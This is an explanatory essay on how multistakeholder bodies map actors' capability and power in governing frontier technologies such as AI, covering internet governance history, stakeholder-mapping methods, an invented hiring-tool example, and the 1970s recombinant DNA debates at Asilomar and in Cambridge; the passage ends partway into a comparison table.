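# How multistakeholder bodies map the capabilities and power of different actors in governing frontier technologies

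## What multistakeholder bodies are and what they claim to add

A multistakeholder body includes at least two of the following, each taking part in its own right: companies, governments, civil society, researchers and affected communities. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and charities. Affected communities are the people who bear a technology's effects, whether or not they use it or have a say in it. Multistakeholder bodies write standards, draft codes of conduct and advise governments. They have long helped run the internet, and they now also deal with frontier technologies, which are new enough that their effects and the rules for them are unsettled. Artificial intelligence is the main current example.

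One common defence of these bodies is that people accept a decision more readily when they helped make it. Another, made by Katya Klinova and Stephanie Bell in *Steering AI for shared prosperity* (2023), a brief for the United Nations, is that a mixed group finds solutions that developers alone would miss. Both worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups and academics. They say developers have technical expertise, work close to where AI is built and used, and hold decision-making power inside the industry, so they are well placed to fix the technology and improve how they develop it. But developers usually lack the ability and expertise to carry out social and governmental solutions. A mixed group, they argue, can analyse more fully what each actor can do and what power it holds, which leads to "a broader and more effective range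 of possible solutions".

An actor's capability is what it has the skill, information, access and resources to do. Its power is its ability to decide, to compel or induce others to act, or to block a decision. An actor can have one without the other. A union may know exactly how a scheduling tool affects its members but be unable to stop an employer from buying it, while a parliament may be able to ban the tool without knowing what it does.

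Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Capability and power lie with different actors.
2. No single actor sees the whole spread.
3. A mixed group sees more of it.
4. Seeing more of it yields more and better solutions.

### What would count as evidence

The spread of capability and power is the easiest of these to check, though it has to be checked separately for each problem. An analyst lists possible measures and notes who could carry out each one and who could block it. This produces an actor map, which records the actors that matter to a problem and the capability and power each has. If the same actor appears beside most of the measures, a mixed group has little to add on that problem.

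To show that no single actor sees the whole, a researcher would have to ask a developer, a ministry and a union to map the actors' capabilities and power separately, and then look for what each left out. Klinova and Bell give a reason to expect gaps: technologists often lack the training and lived experience to foresee harms that others see clearly, and some dismiss what outsiders tell them as non-expert. This is plausible, but it is an argument about technologists, and a ministry with a good research department might draw a decent map alone.

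Testing the premise about mixed groups would require giving a mixed group and a group whose members are all of one kind the same problem, time and resources, then checking both maps against an independent record of who could in fact do what. Even if the mixed group clearly did better, its meetings might not be the reason. The convener (the organisation that calls the group together, picks its members and sets its question) could perhaps get the same map by interviewing the same people one at a time.

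"More and better solutions" combines two results, and a study could find one without the other. Counting the distinct measures on a group's list shows how broad it is, but judging their quality takes outside raters or, better, someone who follows the measures into use. There is also a small gap in Klinova and Bell's reasoning, which moves from what developers cannot *implement* to what a group can *identify*. A developer who cannot pass a law can still think of one. The argument therefore holds only if developers overlook or misjudge social and governmental measures, and their inability to carry out those measures does not show that they do.

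The brief supplies little of this evidence. It was written within the organisation whose committee on AI and jobs it assesses, and it calls its conclusions interim lessons. It reports that a leading AI company and several academics cited the project's research agenda. These citations show that people found the agenda useful, but not what a committee of engineers would have written. The brief is good evidence of how the process went but weak evidence of what would have happened without it. It also acknowledges that non-governmental groups of this kind have no power to regulate or enforce, so a better list may not lead to action.

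They also could not have relied on a large body of research. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019), a review of two decades of writing on the subject, found plenty of literature but few comparisons across cases and issues, few studies with large samples and little survey data. Such evidence is needed to test the premises about mixed groups and better solutions, though laboratory experiments on group problem-solving offer another kind of evidence.

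### "In their respective roles"

Much of the vocabulary comes from a dispute over whether existing institutions were fit to manage the internet. Governments could not settle it in Geneva in December 2003, at the first half of the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations conference. They asked the Secretary-General to set up a group to prepare for the second half. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who took part on an equal footing and in a personal capacity. It met four times and produced a definition that is still in use, which describes internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", in developing and applying the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it.

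The group then listed each actor's roles, producing an early actor map. Governments make laws and treaties, provide oversight, and fight cybercrime. Companies regulate themselves, develop technology and help draft laws. Civil society mobilises citizens and brings in the views of marginalised people. The lists overlap a good deal. All three include capacity-building, best practices, and research on technologies and standards, but only the governments' list includes adopting laws.

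The lists are thin as a map of power, though, because they set out what each sector ought to do but not who can block whom. The most important fact about power appears in the report's discussion of problems. The United States was the only government that took part in authorising changes to the root zone file, the master list at the top of the internet's system of names. The group did not settle on a remedy but proposed four options for what governments should do about oversight. The summit ended without agreement on that point.

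Governments adopted the definition in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which repeats it almost word for word. The next paragraph of the agenda makes policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States". It gives business an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society one "especially at community level". The phrase about respective roles can therefore be read as a description of what each group is able to do or as a limit on what everyone but governments may do, and both readings have survived. In the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/173* (2025), adopted that December, member states reaffirmed the definition and made the Internet Governance Forum, the discussion forum that grew out of the Tunis summit, a permanent part of the United Nations. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025), an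 account of the negotiations by a digital rights organisation, describes a late dispute over whether the forum should have a segment for governments. The compromise was a dialogue among governments in which all stakeholders take part.

The members of an intergovernmental body are states, and they make its decisions. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, require a multistakeholder body to include at least two of four classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), which allows eleven combinations. A treaty among forty states or an association of forty companies therefore does not qualify. They also require participants to share authority under rules of procedure, and found that the way participants do so differs greatly between real cases.

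In practice, the line between multistakeholder and intergovernmental bodies is blurred. Global Partners Digital's *Opening Multilateralism* (2025) cites the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency in which states make the decisions but companies and others can join its sectors and expert groups. When the Council of Europe negotiated its AI treaty, outsiders could send written comments and sit in on plenary sessions, but only states bargained over the text. *Use and Abuse of MSism* (2013) attributes the confusion to two rival meanings of "multistakeholder", since some people take it to mean that everyone participates as an equal and others that one primary party consults the rest and then decides. *Why We Need to Discard the Word Multistakeholder*, an opinion article on the internet industry site CircleID, argues that the internet's own institutions are distinctive because non-state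 actors hold the decision-making power, and that the word hides this. A body's membership list is therefore a poor guide to who can make or block its decisions.

### Three kinds of solution

Klinova and Bell speak of technical fixes and of social and governmental solutions without defining them. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, coined the related term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018). Two days after the Watts riots in Los Angeles ended that August, Weinberg wrote to a science adviser of President Johnson, suggesting that the government might air-condition slum dwellings because riots seemed to come in hot weather. In a second letter he put the cost at $40 million for some 150,000 homes. He admitted that the idea might sound cynical, but he thought it might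 buy time for deeper changes.

The following year, Weinberg (1966) turned the idea into a general argument in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* A social problem, he argued, exists because many people behave in ways that society finds unacceptable, and solving it means persuading each of them to behave differently. Solving a technological problem takes "many fewer individual decisions". His best example is birth control. A woman must be motivated to take the pill every day, whereas an intrauterine device requires that motivation only once. Safer cars similarly protect drunk drivers without first getting them to sober up. Weinberg acknowledged that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, that putting one into effect takes "a positive social action", and that technology will never replace social engineering.

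Weinberg's "social engineering" covered law as well as moral, educational and organisational devices. For the question of who can do what, that is too coarse, because a charity can run a campaign and cannot pass a statute. Three kinds of measure are more useful:

- A technical fix changes the technology itself or the way it is built.
- A social solution changes the conduct, norms or arrangements of people and organisations without public authority.
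- A governmental solution uses public authority or public money, as with law, enforcement, tax or procurement.

The Tunis Agenda's paragraph on spam contains all three. It calls for technical measures, for educating consumers and businesses, and for legislation and law enforcement.

Many measures are harder to classify. Some developers publish an AI model's trained parameters, so that others can run it, under a licence that forbids certain uses, such as harassment. The licence does not change the model's files. It relies on the people who download the model to follow its terms, which makes it a social solution, at least until the developer goes to court and involves public authority. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) examined almost 650,000 licensed model repositories and found such licences, known as responsible-AI licences, on 12.1%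 of them and open-source licences on 61.5%. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that responsible-AI licences help to express expectations but cannot govern later harms on their own.

A legally required watermark is even harder to classify, because it combines a technical fix with a legal duty. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI output that software can detect. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to add one. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that this duty falls on whoever provides the app or web tool, not on the developer of the underlying model. Article 50 also requires people who use such systems to make deepfakes to disclose it. The watermark and the two duties are separate measures, and a watermark can exist without a duty to use it. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026)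 recounts that Google deployed a text watermark in 2024, before any duty applied, while OpenAI built one and withheld it. The legal duty also depends on the technology, since the Act requires marks to be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", as quoted in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025).

Asking who must act also reveals a gap in verification. Providers' duties took effect in August 2026, and roughly 190 signatories of a code of practice have promised detection systems. But according to *Watermarks Without Verification*, the law does not require anyone independent of the vendor to audit the mark.

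Whether an age check is a technical, governmental or social solution depends on its design. Software that estimates a user's age from a photograph is a technical solution if the company adopts it voluntarily. It is also a governmental solution if a law requires the company to use it or if it relies on a state-issued digital identity. If parents or schools decide who may log in, the solution is social.

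Cases like these feed a deeper objection, that technology and society cannot be separated at all. The usual shorthand for this view is the title of Langdon Winner's essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", which appeared in *Modern Technology* (1980), an issue of Daedalus. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) reports that critics of the technological fix have given reasons to think it has cultural, ethical and political dimensions of its own. Weinberg's examples support these critics. Johnston points out that the intrauterine device, unlike the pill, always involved a medical authority, and suggests that fixes may work best when they move power towards the technologists and away from the people on the receiving end. Weinberg's fixes also needed few individual decisions partly because a government would make the main one. Anti-poverty or housing funds would have paid for the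 air conditioners, and he wanted public spending of about $4 billion a year on nuclear desalination.

The objection is right about the devices themselves, but the three kinds sort measures by who must act. Even when a device is entirely social, we can still identify who has to redesign the product, who has to change a habit, and who has to approve the funding. Weinberg's own argument relied on this when he compared how many people had to make a decision.

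A drawback of this reply is that one policy can appear under two or three headings. That makes it harder to measure a group's range of solutions, the set of distinct measures it identifies before choosing among them. For example, one committee may list "mandatory watermarking" as a single idea, while another lists a watermark, a law that requires it and an auditor to test it. The second committee would then seem to have three times as many solutions. A fair count has to break both lists into steps that a particular actor could take before comparing them.

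## Methods for mapping who can do what

After breaking a policy into steps, an analyst must find an actor that can take each one. Management scholars, development researchers and lawyers have devised several ways to do this, most of them long before anyone applied them to AI.

An invented example makes the methods easier to compare. A vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants' CVs, and an employer uses it to reject the lowest scorers without anyone reading their applications. Long gaps in employment lower the score, so the employer rejects many disabled applicants who could do the job. A regulator enforces the law against discrimination in hiring, and a disability organisation hears from some of the rejected applicants. The applicants never use the tool, and most do not know it exists.

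### Ranking actors by power

The most familiar method is the power-interest grid, which also goes by the name of Mendelow's matrix, according to the Open University's *Power versus interest*. The instructions in Bryson (2004), in *Stakeholder Identification and Analysis Techniques*, need only paper and pens. A planning team tapes four flip-chart sheets to a wall and draws two axes, with interest running upwards and power running across. Members write the name of each stakeholder, meaning anyone who can affect the issue or whom it affects, on a sticky label. A facilitator places the labels, and the team moves them around until everyone is satisfied. The four corners have names:

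- Players have both power and interest.
- Subjects have interest but little power.
- Context setters have power but little direct interest.
- The crowd has little of either.

In the hiring example, the vendor and the employer are players. The regulator may be a context setter if it has hundreds of other industries to watch. The disability organisation and the rejected applicants are subjects, though the team may overlook the applicants.

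Some analysts count people as stakeholders only if they have the power to affect an organisation's future. That definition would exclude the applicants before anyone drew the grid. Bryson notes that the management scholars Eden and Ackermann, from whom he takes the grid, define stakeholders this way. He advises public managers to start from a broader definition that includes "the nominally powerless".

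A team can also overlook affected people when it scores interest. Bryson means interest in the political sense of having a stake, so a rejected applicant should score high. But a team that judges interest by who complains will put affected people who have never heard of the tool in the crowd. A table in *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* gives the usual advice that there is "only little need to consider this group" unless its status changes. It also recommends empowering supportive subjects and managing unsupportive ones, which is poor advice if the subjects are right to object.

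Even applicants placed in the correct corner may gain little from it. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, works through a grid for an AI project in its 2025 draft *Identifying and Engaging with Stakeholders for an AI (AAA) System Project*. It observes that the usual advice is only to keep the low-power, high-interest group informed, and changes this to "actively engage". Its examples for that corner are end users, academics and non-governmental organisations. It puts the general public in the bottom corner, among those to monitor.

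The grid gives priority to powerful actors, but the people most harmed by a technology often have very little power. It also leaves out what people know. The disability organisation may be the only one of the four that understands why its members' CVs have gaps, but it still appears on the grid as weak.

The grid can still be useful to weak groups, because a team can use it to look for allies as well as to decide whom to neglect. In *What to do when stakeholders matter*, Bryson, Cunningham and Lokkesmoe made it one of five analyses for a project on African American men in Hennepin County, Minnesota. Bryson cites that work to show that a grid can help advance the interests of the relatively powerless.

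The evidence that mapping improves decisions is indirect. Bryson relies on Paul Nutt's study of 400 strategic decisions, half of which failed, largely because decision makers had not considered the interests of key stakeholders or the information they held. This is a good reason to identify key stakeholders, but the study did not test any particular chart. Bryson presents the benefit of stakeholder analysis as a hypothesis.

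In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a finer sorting. They asked whether each stakeholder has power, whether its claim is legitimate, and whether the claim is urgent, meaning that delay matters and the claim is important to the person making it. They expected managers to pay more attention to a stakeholder the more of these attributes they perceived in it. The combinations give seven classes:

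| Attributes | Class |
|---|---|
| Power only | Dormant |
| Legitimacy only | Discretionary |
| Urgency only | Demanding |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous |
| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent |
| All three | Definitive |

The rejected applicants are dependent stakeholders. Their claim is legitimate and urgent, but they need somebody with power to take it up. This term is more useful than "subjects" because it separates what they have from what they lack and suggests a remedy, such as an alliance with the regulator. *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) traces how research on the scheme has developed since.

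The scheme is seriously limited as a way of mapping who can do what, though, because it records the attributes that managers perceive, not what anybody is able to do. It was meant to explain whom managers notice. An employer that has never thought about disabled applicants, for example, will see neither legitimacy nor urgency in their position.

### Drawing the links between actors

Both schemes position each actor separately, but much of an actor's power depends on its relationships with others. The vendor may fully control its software but change it only when a large customer asks. Bryson describes influence diagrams that show these relationships. The team pencils arrows on a finished grid from each actor to those it influences, agrees on the main direction of each arrow and looks for the most central actors. A further diagram for each actor records the sources of its power, which may be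 support it can give, such as money or votes, or sanctions it can impose, such as regulatory action.

Net-Map combines several of these ideas in one exercise. Eva Schiffer developed it at the International Food Policy Research Institute, and Schiffer (2007), in *Net Map Manual*, already listed improving multistakeholder governance among its uses. Bosch, Scheiterle and colleagues (2024), in *Net-Map*, describe four steps, carried out on a large sheet of paper:

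1. Participants name the actors that influence a particular outcome and write each on a card.
2. They draw arrows between the cards, with a different colour for each kind of link, such as money, information or authority.
3. They stack chess pieces or similar objects beside each card, with taller towers for actors that have more influence on the outcome.
4. They mark each actor's goals and whether it supports or opposes the outcome.

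Schiffer and Waale (2008), in *Tracing Power and Influence in Networks*, used the method with a multistakeholder body, the White Volta Basin Board in northern Ghana. The board had begun work in 2006 and had 17 members. Most came from government agencies concerned with water, while three represented non-governmental organisations, researchers and the traditional chiefs. The most complex map in the study had 47 actors, far more than the board had members. Schiffer and Waale also drew separate diagrams of formal command, funding and advice, because the actor that gives orders may not be the one that provides money or advice.

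The towers correct a weakness in ordinary network analysis, which infers power from an actor's position. Two standard measures are betweenness, which is high for an actor that connects others who have no direct link, and closeness, which is high for an actor that can reach everyone in a few steps. Schiffer and Waale give the counterexample of a donor whose only link is a flow of money to one local department. The donor scores very low on both measures but may still have a lot of influence on policy. The regulator in the hiring example could be similar, with one arrow to the employer and the tallest tower on the sheet.

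However, the towers record what participants believe about power and are willing to say. Bosch and colleagues warn that people in hierarchical settings may not want to rate their superiors, that researchers may overlook marginalised actors, and that maps are hard to compare when groups define power differently. They suggest asking directly about hidden and neglected actors, and interviewing very powerful or marginal people on their own.

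Maps drawn in separate interviews can also help test whether any single actor has a complete picture. Bosch and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions between the maps. A contradiction shows only that at least one map is wrong, so the researcher would still need documents or other evidence to find out which.

### Following the levers and the product

A tall tower indicates that the regulator matters without indicating what it could do. For that, a scheme by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig is more helpful. In the late 1990s he argued that four things constrain what people do:

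- Law threatens them with punishment.
- Norms expose them to the disapproval of others.
- The market sets the price of what they want.
- Architecture, meaning the way a place or a piece of software is built, makes some actions easy and others impossible.

The constraints also act on each other. A government that wants fewer people to smoke can ban smoking in some places, tax cigarettes, pay for a campaign that makes smoking less acceptable, or regulate how much nicotine a cigarette contains. All four policies use law, but the last three work by changing the price, social norms, and the cigarette itself.

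An analyst can use the scheme as a checklist. For the hiring tool, the analyst might list fines for discrimination (law), employers no longer buying tools that lack evidence of fairness (market), recruiters coming to regard rejecting applications unread as bad practice (norms), and a score that ignores gaps in employment (architecture). The headings roughly match the division into governmental, social and technical measures, except that market measures can be social, such as a boycott by employers, or governmental, such as a public procurement rule.

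The checklist doesn't name specific actors. It lists "norms", for example, but the analyst still has to find out which recruiters' association or trade paper could shift them. Klinova had to do the same when applying the scheme to AI and jobs.

Supply-chain maps identify some of the actors by tracing a product from one party to the next. ForHumanity's draft includes a simple one, in which Company A makes an AI system and sells it to Company B, a government contractor, which sets it up for a government to use. Other clients buy from the maker or from resellers. At the end of the chain, the diagram separates end users, who operate the system, from passive recipients, who are affected by it without using it. Disabled applicants are among the recipients, so a map that follows the chain to its end at least includes them.

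Supply-chain mapping is most useful for showing who has access to what. With a hiring tool, for example, the vendor can retrain the scoring model, while the employer may be able to change only the cut-off score. If the employer bought the tool through a reseller, the vendor may not even know which jobs it is used for. Regulators and disability organisations never handle the product, so a strict supply-chain map leaves them out. Analysts can add such actors and list the measures open to each, as a matrix of safeguards by actor does for open-weight models. Multicriteria mapping instead starts with the options and has participants score them.

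### Recent maps of AI

Casovan and Sentinella (2025), in *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem*, drew a map for the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Their diagram has fifteen actors, including legislators, standard setters, investors, auditors and civil society. Four of them form a supply chain:

- Input suppliers provide data, models and computing power.
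- Developers build AI systems or general-purpose models.
- Distributors license or import models, or integrate them into products.
- Deployers put systems to use in their own organisations.

An accompanying table describes what fourteen of the fifteen actors do. It omits end users, who appear in the diagram as a source of consumer influence. Neither the table nor the diagram includes people who are affected by a system but don't use it. In the hiring example, the user is the employer's recruiter, so rejected applicants are represented only if a civil society group speaks for them. The map works well as a directory of the field, especially of its many kinds of professionals and vendors. Like the Working Group on Internet Governance's lists of roles twenty years earlier, it describes what actors do but not who can stop whom.

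Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) focus mainly on power in *The Digital Gorilla*, and divide society into People, the State, Enterprises and AI. They treat an AI system as an actor when others respond to its outputs as decisions, have to organise their behaviour around it and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or should be a legal person. The invented hiring tool would probably qualify, since the employer treats a low score as a rejection.

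The four actors can hold five kinds of power:

- Economic power allocates or withholds money, labour and other resources.
- Epistemic power controls data and information systems.
- Narrative power shapes opinion and behaviour through communication.
- Authoritative power rests on people accepting an actor's right to command.
- Physical power uses force or controls movement and access.

One table in the paper gives examples of each kind for each actor, and another lists the checks each actor has on the others. People can restrain companies through consumer choice, strikes, reputational damage and lawsuits. Companies can restrain the state through lobbying, political donations and the state's reliance on their infrastructure.

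This improves on a grid with a single power axis. A rejected applicant has no economic power over the employer but may be able to sue it, and a map with several kinds of power can record both facts. The choice of actors is less helpful. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give universities and non-governmental organisations no category of their own, and assign each to one of the main actors according to who funds it and whom it answers to. A disability organisation that depends on public grants might therefore count as part of the State even while it campaigns against a ministry. The "People" category is also very broad, and includes both the rejected applicants and the recruiters.

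Whether the map should give AI its own box depends on what the map is for. The box shows where a decision is now made, which matters if nobody reads job applicants' CVs. It is less useful for assigning remedies. The paper acknowledges that rebuilding trust after an AI system fails takes outside human intervention, and people, states or companies would carry out all the checks on AI that it lists. Its tables illustrate a theory of power in liberal democracies with market economies and do not measure how much power each actor holds.

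*Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires in which twelve decision makers from academia, government, business and civil society answered questions about their own power. The paper presents them as fictional characters with real answers. It briefly assesses thirteen "levers of power", which range from regulators and formal governance to norms, labels and influential conferences. It describes regulators as "lacking in purview", organisations that represent collective interests as "few and far between", and norms as in flux but accessible. It also proposes five hypotheses, including that informal methods are gaining leverage as formal ones fall behind, and that informal influence remains elitist.

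The most useful finding for mapping is that almost all the decision makers who answered the question said stakeholders could contact them, yet few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their institutions. Mackenzie and colleagues think this claimed openness conflicts with how inaccessible most of these people are to the public. An analyst who interviewed only decision makers would map a channel of access that the disability organisation might never have managed to use.

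One senator checked what interest groups told him by asking who disagreed with them and why, and he discounted the view of any group that had left out a major objection. The researchers acknowledge that twelve people, all working in North America or Europe, are too few to establish a general pattern. The published table gives the verdicts on the levers without the detailed analysis behind them.

### What a group can do and what it can agree on

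All these methods begin with actors. To compare what different groups could achieve, it is easier to begin with measures and work out what each one takes. Here are eight that might help with the invented hiring tool:

| | Measure | Kind | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop lowering scores for gaps in employment | Technical | Vendor: access to the model |
| 2 | Give no score to CVs unlike those the model learned from | Technical | Vendor: access to the model and its training data |
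| 3 | Have a recruiter read every CV the tool rejects | Social | Vendor: release of the rejected CVs. Employer: staff time |
| 4 | Let any applicant choose an interview instead of a score | Social | Employer: control of hiring policy |
| 5 | Order employers to publish rejection rates for disabled applicants | Governmental | Regulator: legal authority. Employer: hiring records |
| 6 | Fine companies whose tools unlawfully reject disabled applicants | Governmental | Regulator: powers to inspect and fine |
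| 7 | Test each new version on CVs from disabled volunteers | Technical | Vendor: a test system. Disability organisation: contacts and the volunteers' trust |
| 8 | Give rejected applicants an adviser who helps them seek a second look | Social | Disability organisation: trained advisers. Employer: power to reopen applications |

The vendor alone can find and carry out measures 1 and 2. The vendor and the employer together can manage four, those two and the regulator can manage six, and all four actors can manage all eight. This assumes that a group with everything a measure requires will also think of it, which real groups often fail to do.

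The disability organisation could not carry out any of the eight measures alone, and a power-interest grid would probably rank it last of the four. Yet without it, the group would lose two measures. One of those is a technical fix, so a mixed group may have something to add even in the developer's own area of expertise.

Being able to carry out a measure is different from agreeing to it. Suppose the vendor rejects measures 5, 6 and 7, because bad publicity and fines would put off customers and outside testing would delay its releases. The employer rejects 3, which costs staff time, and 5, which might embarrass it. The other two actors accept everything. Between them the vendor and the employer have rejected four different measures, since both object to 5. If the group acts only by unanimity, four are left:

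| Members | Measures they can carry out | Measures all of them accept | Measures that pass both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Vendor and employer | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Vendor, employer and regulator | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| All four | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Options 1, 2, 4 and 8 remain, of which two are technical fixes and two are social solutions. Both governmental measures were eliminated. This follows from the preferences invented here, but it would not be surprising wherever companies can veto a law that would bind them.

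Simple set notation, which none of the mapping methods above uses, makes the contrast general. For a group *G*, let *F*(*G*) be the set of measures whose requirements its members can meet between them. Let *A*(*G*) be the set of measures that every member accepts, which is the intersection of the members' individual lists. If a larger group *H* contains all of *G*, then:

*F*(*G*) ⊆ *F*(*H*) and *A*(*H*) ⊆ *A*(*G*)

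Adding members to a group never reduces the set of measures it can carry out and never expands the set that all its members accept. The number of measures in both sets, *F*(*G*) ∩ *A*(*G*), can rise or fall. In the example, it rises from two to four. But if the regulator had rejected measure 4, perhaps because an optional interview would give the vendor an excuse not to repair the tool, adding the regulator would have cut the number from three to two.

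If measures needed three votes out of four instead of unanimity, seven would pass and only the fifth would fail. But passing a measure does not provide the staff or software to carry it out. The employer could still decline to read the rejected CVs, and the vendor to run the outside tests.

The regulator, however, does not need anyone's vote for measures 5 and 6 if it has the legal powers the example gives it. If each actor used the power it holds outside the meeting, six measures would go ahead, all except 3 and 7. A list of members and their skills would not be enough to predict this. An analyst would also need to know the group's decision rule, who can withhold something a measure requires, and who can compel them to provide it.

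The set notation also assumes that members contribute everything they have. A vendor might share its rejection data with a customer but stop once a regulator joins, so adding a member could reduce what the group can do. The notation also holds preferences fixed, although people sometimes change their minds when they talk to each other. The employer might agree to have its recruiters read the rejected CVs after the disability organisation introduced it to some of the good candidates it had turned away.

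## Recombinant DNA: a scientists' meeting and a citizens' board

In the 1970s, two groups with very different members had to judge, within two years of each other, whether and how research on recombinant DNA should go ahead. One was a conference of scientists in California, and the other was a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece of DNA from one organism and joining it to a carrier molecule, or vector. They then put it into a host cell, which copies it as it multiplies. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, or genes for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, might escape from a laboratory and infect people, but nobody knew how likely this was.

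Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend two types of experiment. The committee also asked the NIH director to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

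### Asilomar, February 1975

The meeting lasted three and a half days at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say over the invitations. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants: 83 from American research, governmental and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers chose people who did this research, were considering it, or could help assess its hazards, and did not seek official representatives of any agency. Participants from government and industry therefore came as scientists. A few lawyers spoke, but Asilomar was not a multistakeholder body.

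The organisers asked whether the pause should end and, if so, how scientists could work with the least risk to laboratory staff, the public, animals and plants. This made the problem one of laboratory safety. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended building containment into the design of each experiment and matching it to the estimated risk.

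Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. At the lowest of four risk levels, researchers only had to follow the ordinary rules of a clinical laboratory, such as not eating at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, at negative pressure, and shower on the way out. Biological containment uses hosts and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an organism that escapes will probably die. The conference expected such organisms to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Biological containment depended on specialist knowledge. Fredrickson recalls that after a session on it, a group of virus specialists worked late and had a safer vector designed on paper by morning.

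The statement also covered training, health checks for staff, and annual meetings to reassess the risks. It listed experiments that scientists should put off, including work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. It contained a small piece of an actor map: molecular biologists did not usually study how bacteria survive in nature, so they would need to work with people who did.

The final session shows who had power at the meeting. The organising committee had written the draft overnight, and Berg called the last vote as the lunch bell rang. One scientist protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording, but only about four people voted against it. The previous evening, the lawyers had warned that government would insist on a say, and one had suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the rules. In Fredrickson's account, the warning made the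 scientists more determined to agree among themselves.

Other subjects got little or no attention. GMWatch (2025), a site critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the meeting excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses of the research, and focused "on the means, not the ends". The meeting included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers mostly discussed regulation and liability. The statement warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, but did not propose how to address them. Participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, which argued that such decisions required public participation, but they did not formally discuss the letter.

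NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued the full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They ranked physical containment from P1 to P4, with P4 the strictest, and added requirements for biological containment. NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded much of the research, but they did not bind companies that took no NIH money.

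### The Cambridge board, 1976–77

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, and several of its own biologists objected. After a local newspaper put the dispute on its cover, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought the university for years, called public hearings. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that the hearings turned a question of national research policy into one of public health in a crowded city. This mattered legally because Massachusetts cities had broad powers to prevent anything that might injure their residents' health.

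On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted for a review board, and later extended the moratorium.

James Sullivan, the city manager, picked the members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two other designs. If he appointed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. If he appointed scientists, he thought it would be extremely hard to find any without a fixed view. He settled on the city's health commissioner as chair and eight residents:

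- a structural engineer
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
- a businessman and former mayor, Daniel Hayes
- a former city councillor
- an academic in urban and environmental policy, Sheldon Krimsky

The board had eight members when it reported, with Hayes as chairman. It was a borderline case of a multistakeholder body, because nearly all its members took part as residents of the affected city and Sullivan had turned down the more obviously mixed design. Different stakeholders came together mostly in the hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. According to Cambridge Day (2026), the members ran the board like a jury and heard arguments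 from both sides.

The board could ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, take questions from residents and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. It could only advise, and its main question was limited to whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter rules than NIH's. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the Harvard biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the rules were strict enough even for P4 experiments. The council voted down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then passed the ordinance 9–0 on 7 February.

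### What Cambridge added

The table sorts the measures in the Asilomar statement and the new ones in the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). An ordinance is law, so everything in it is in one sense governmental, but to make the comparison useful, the last row includes only measures that need a public body to act.

| Kind | Asilomar statement | New in the Cambridge ordinance |
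|---|---|---|
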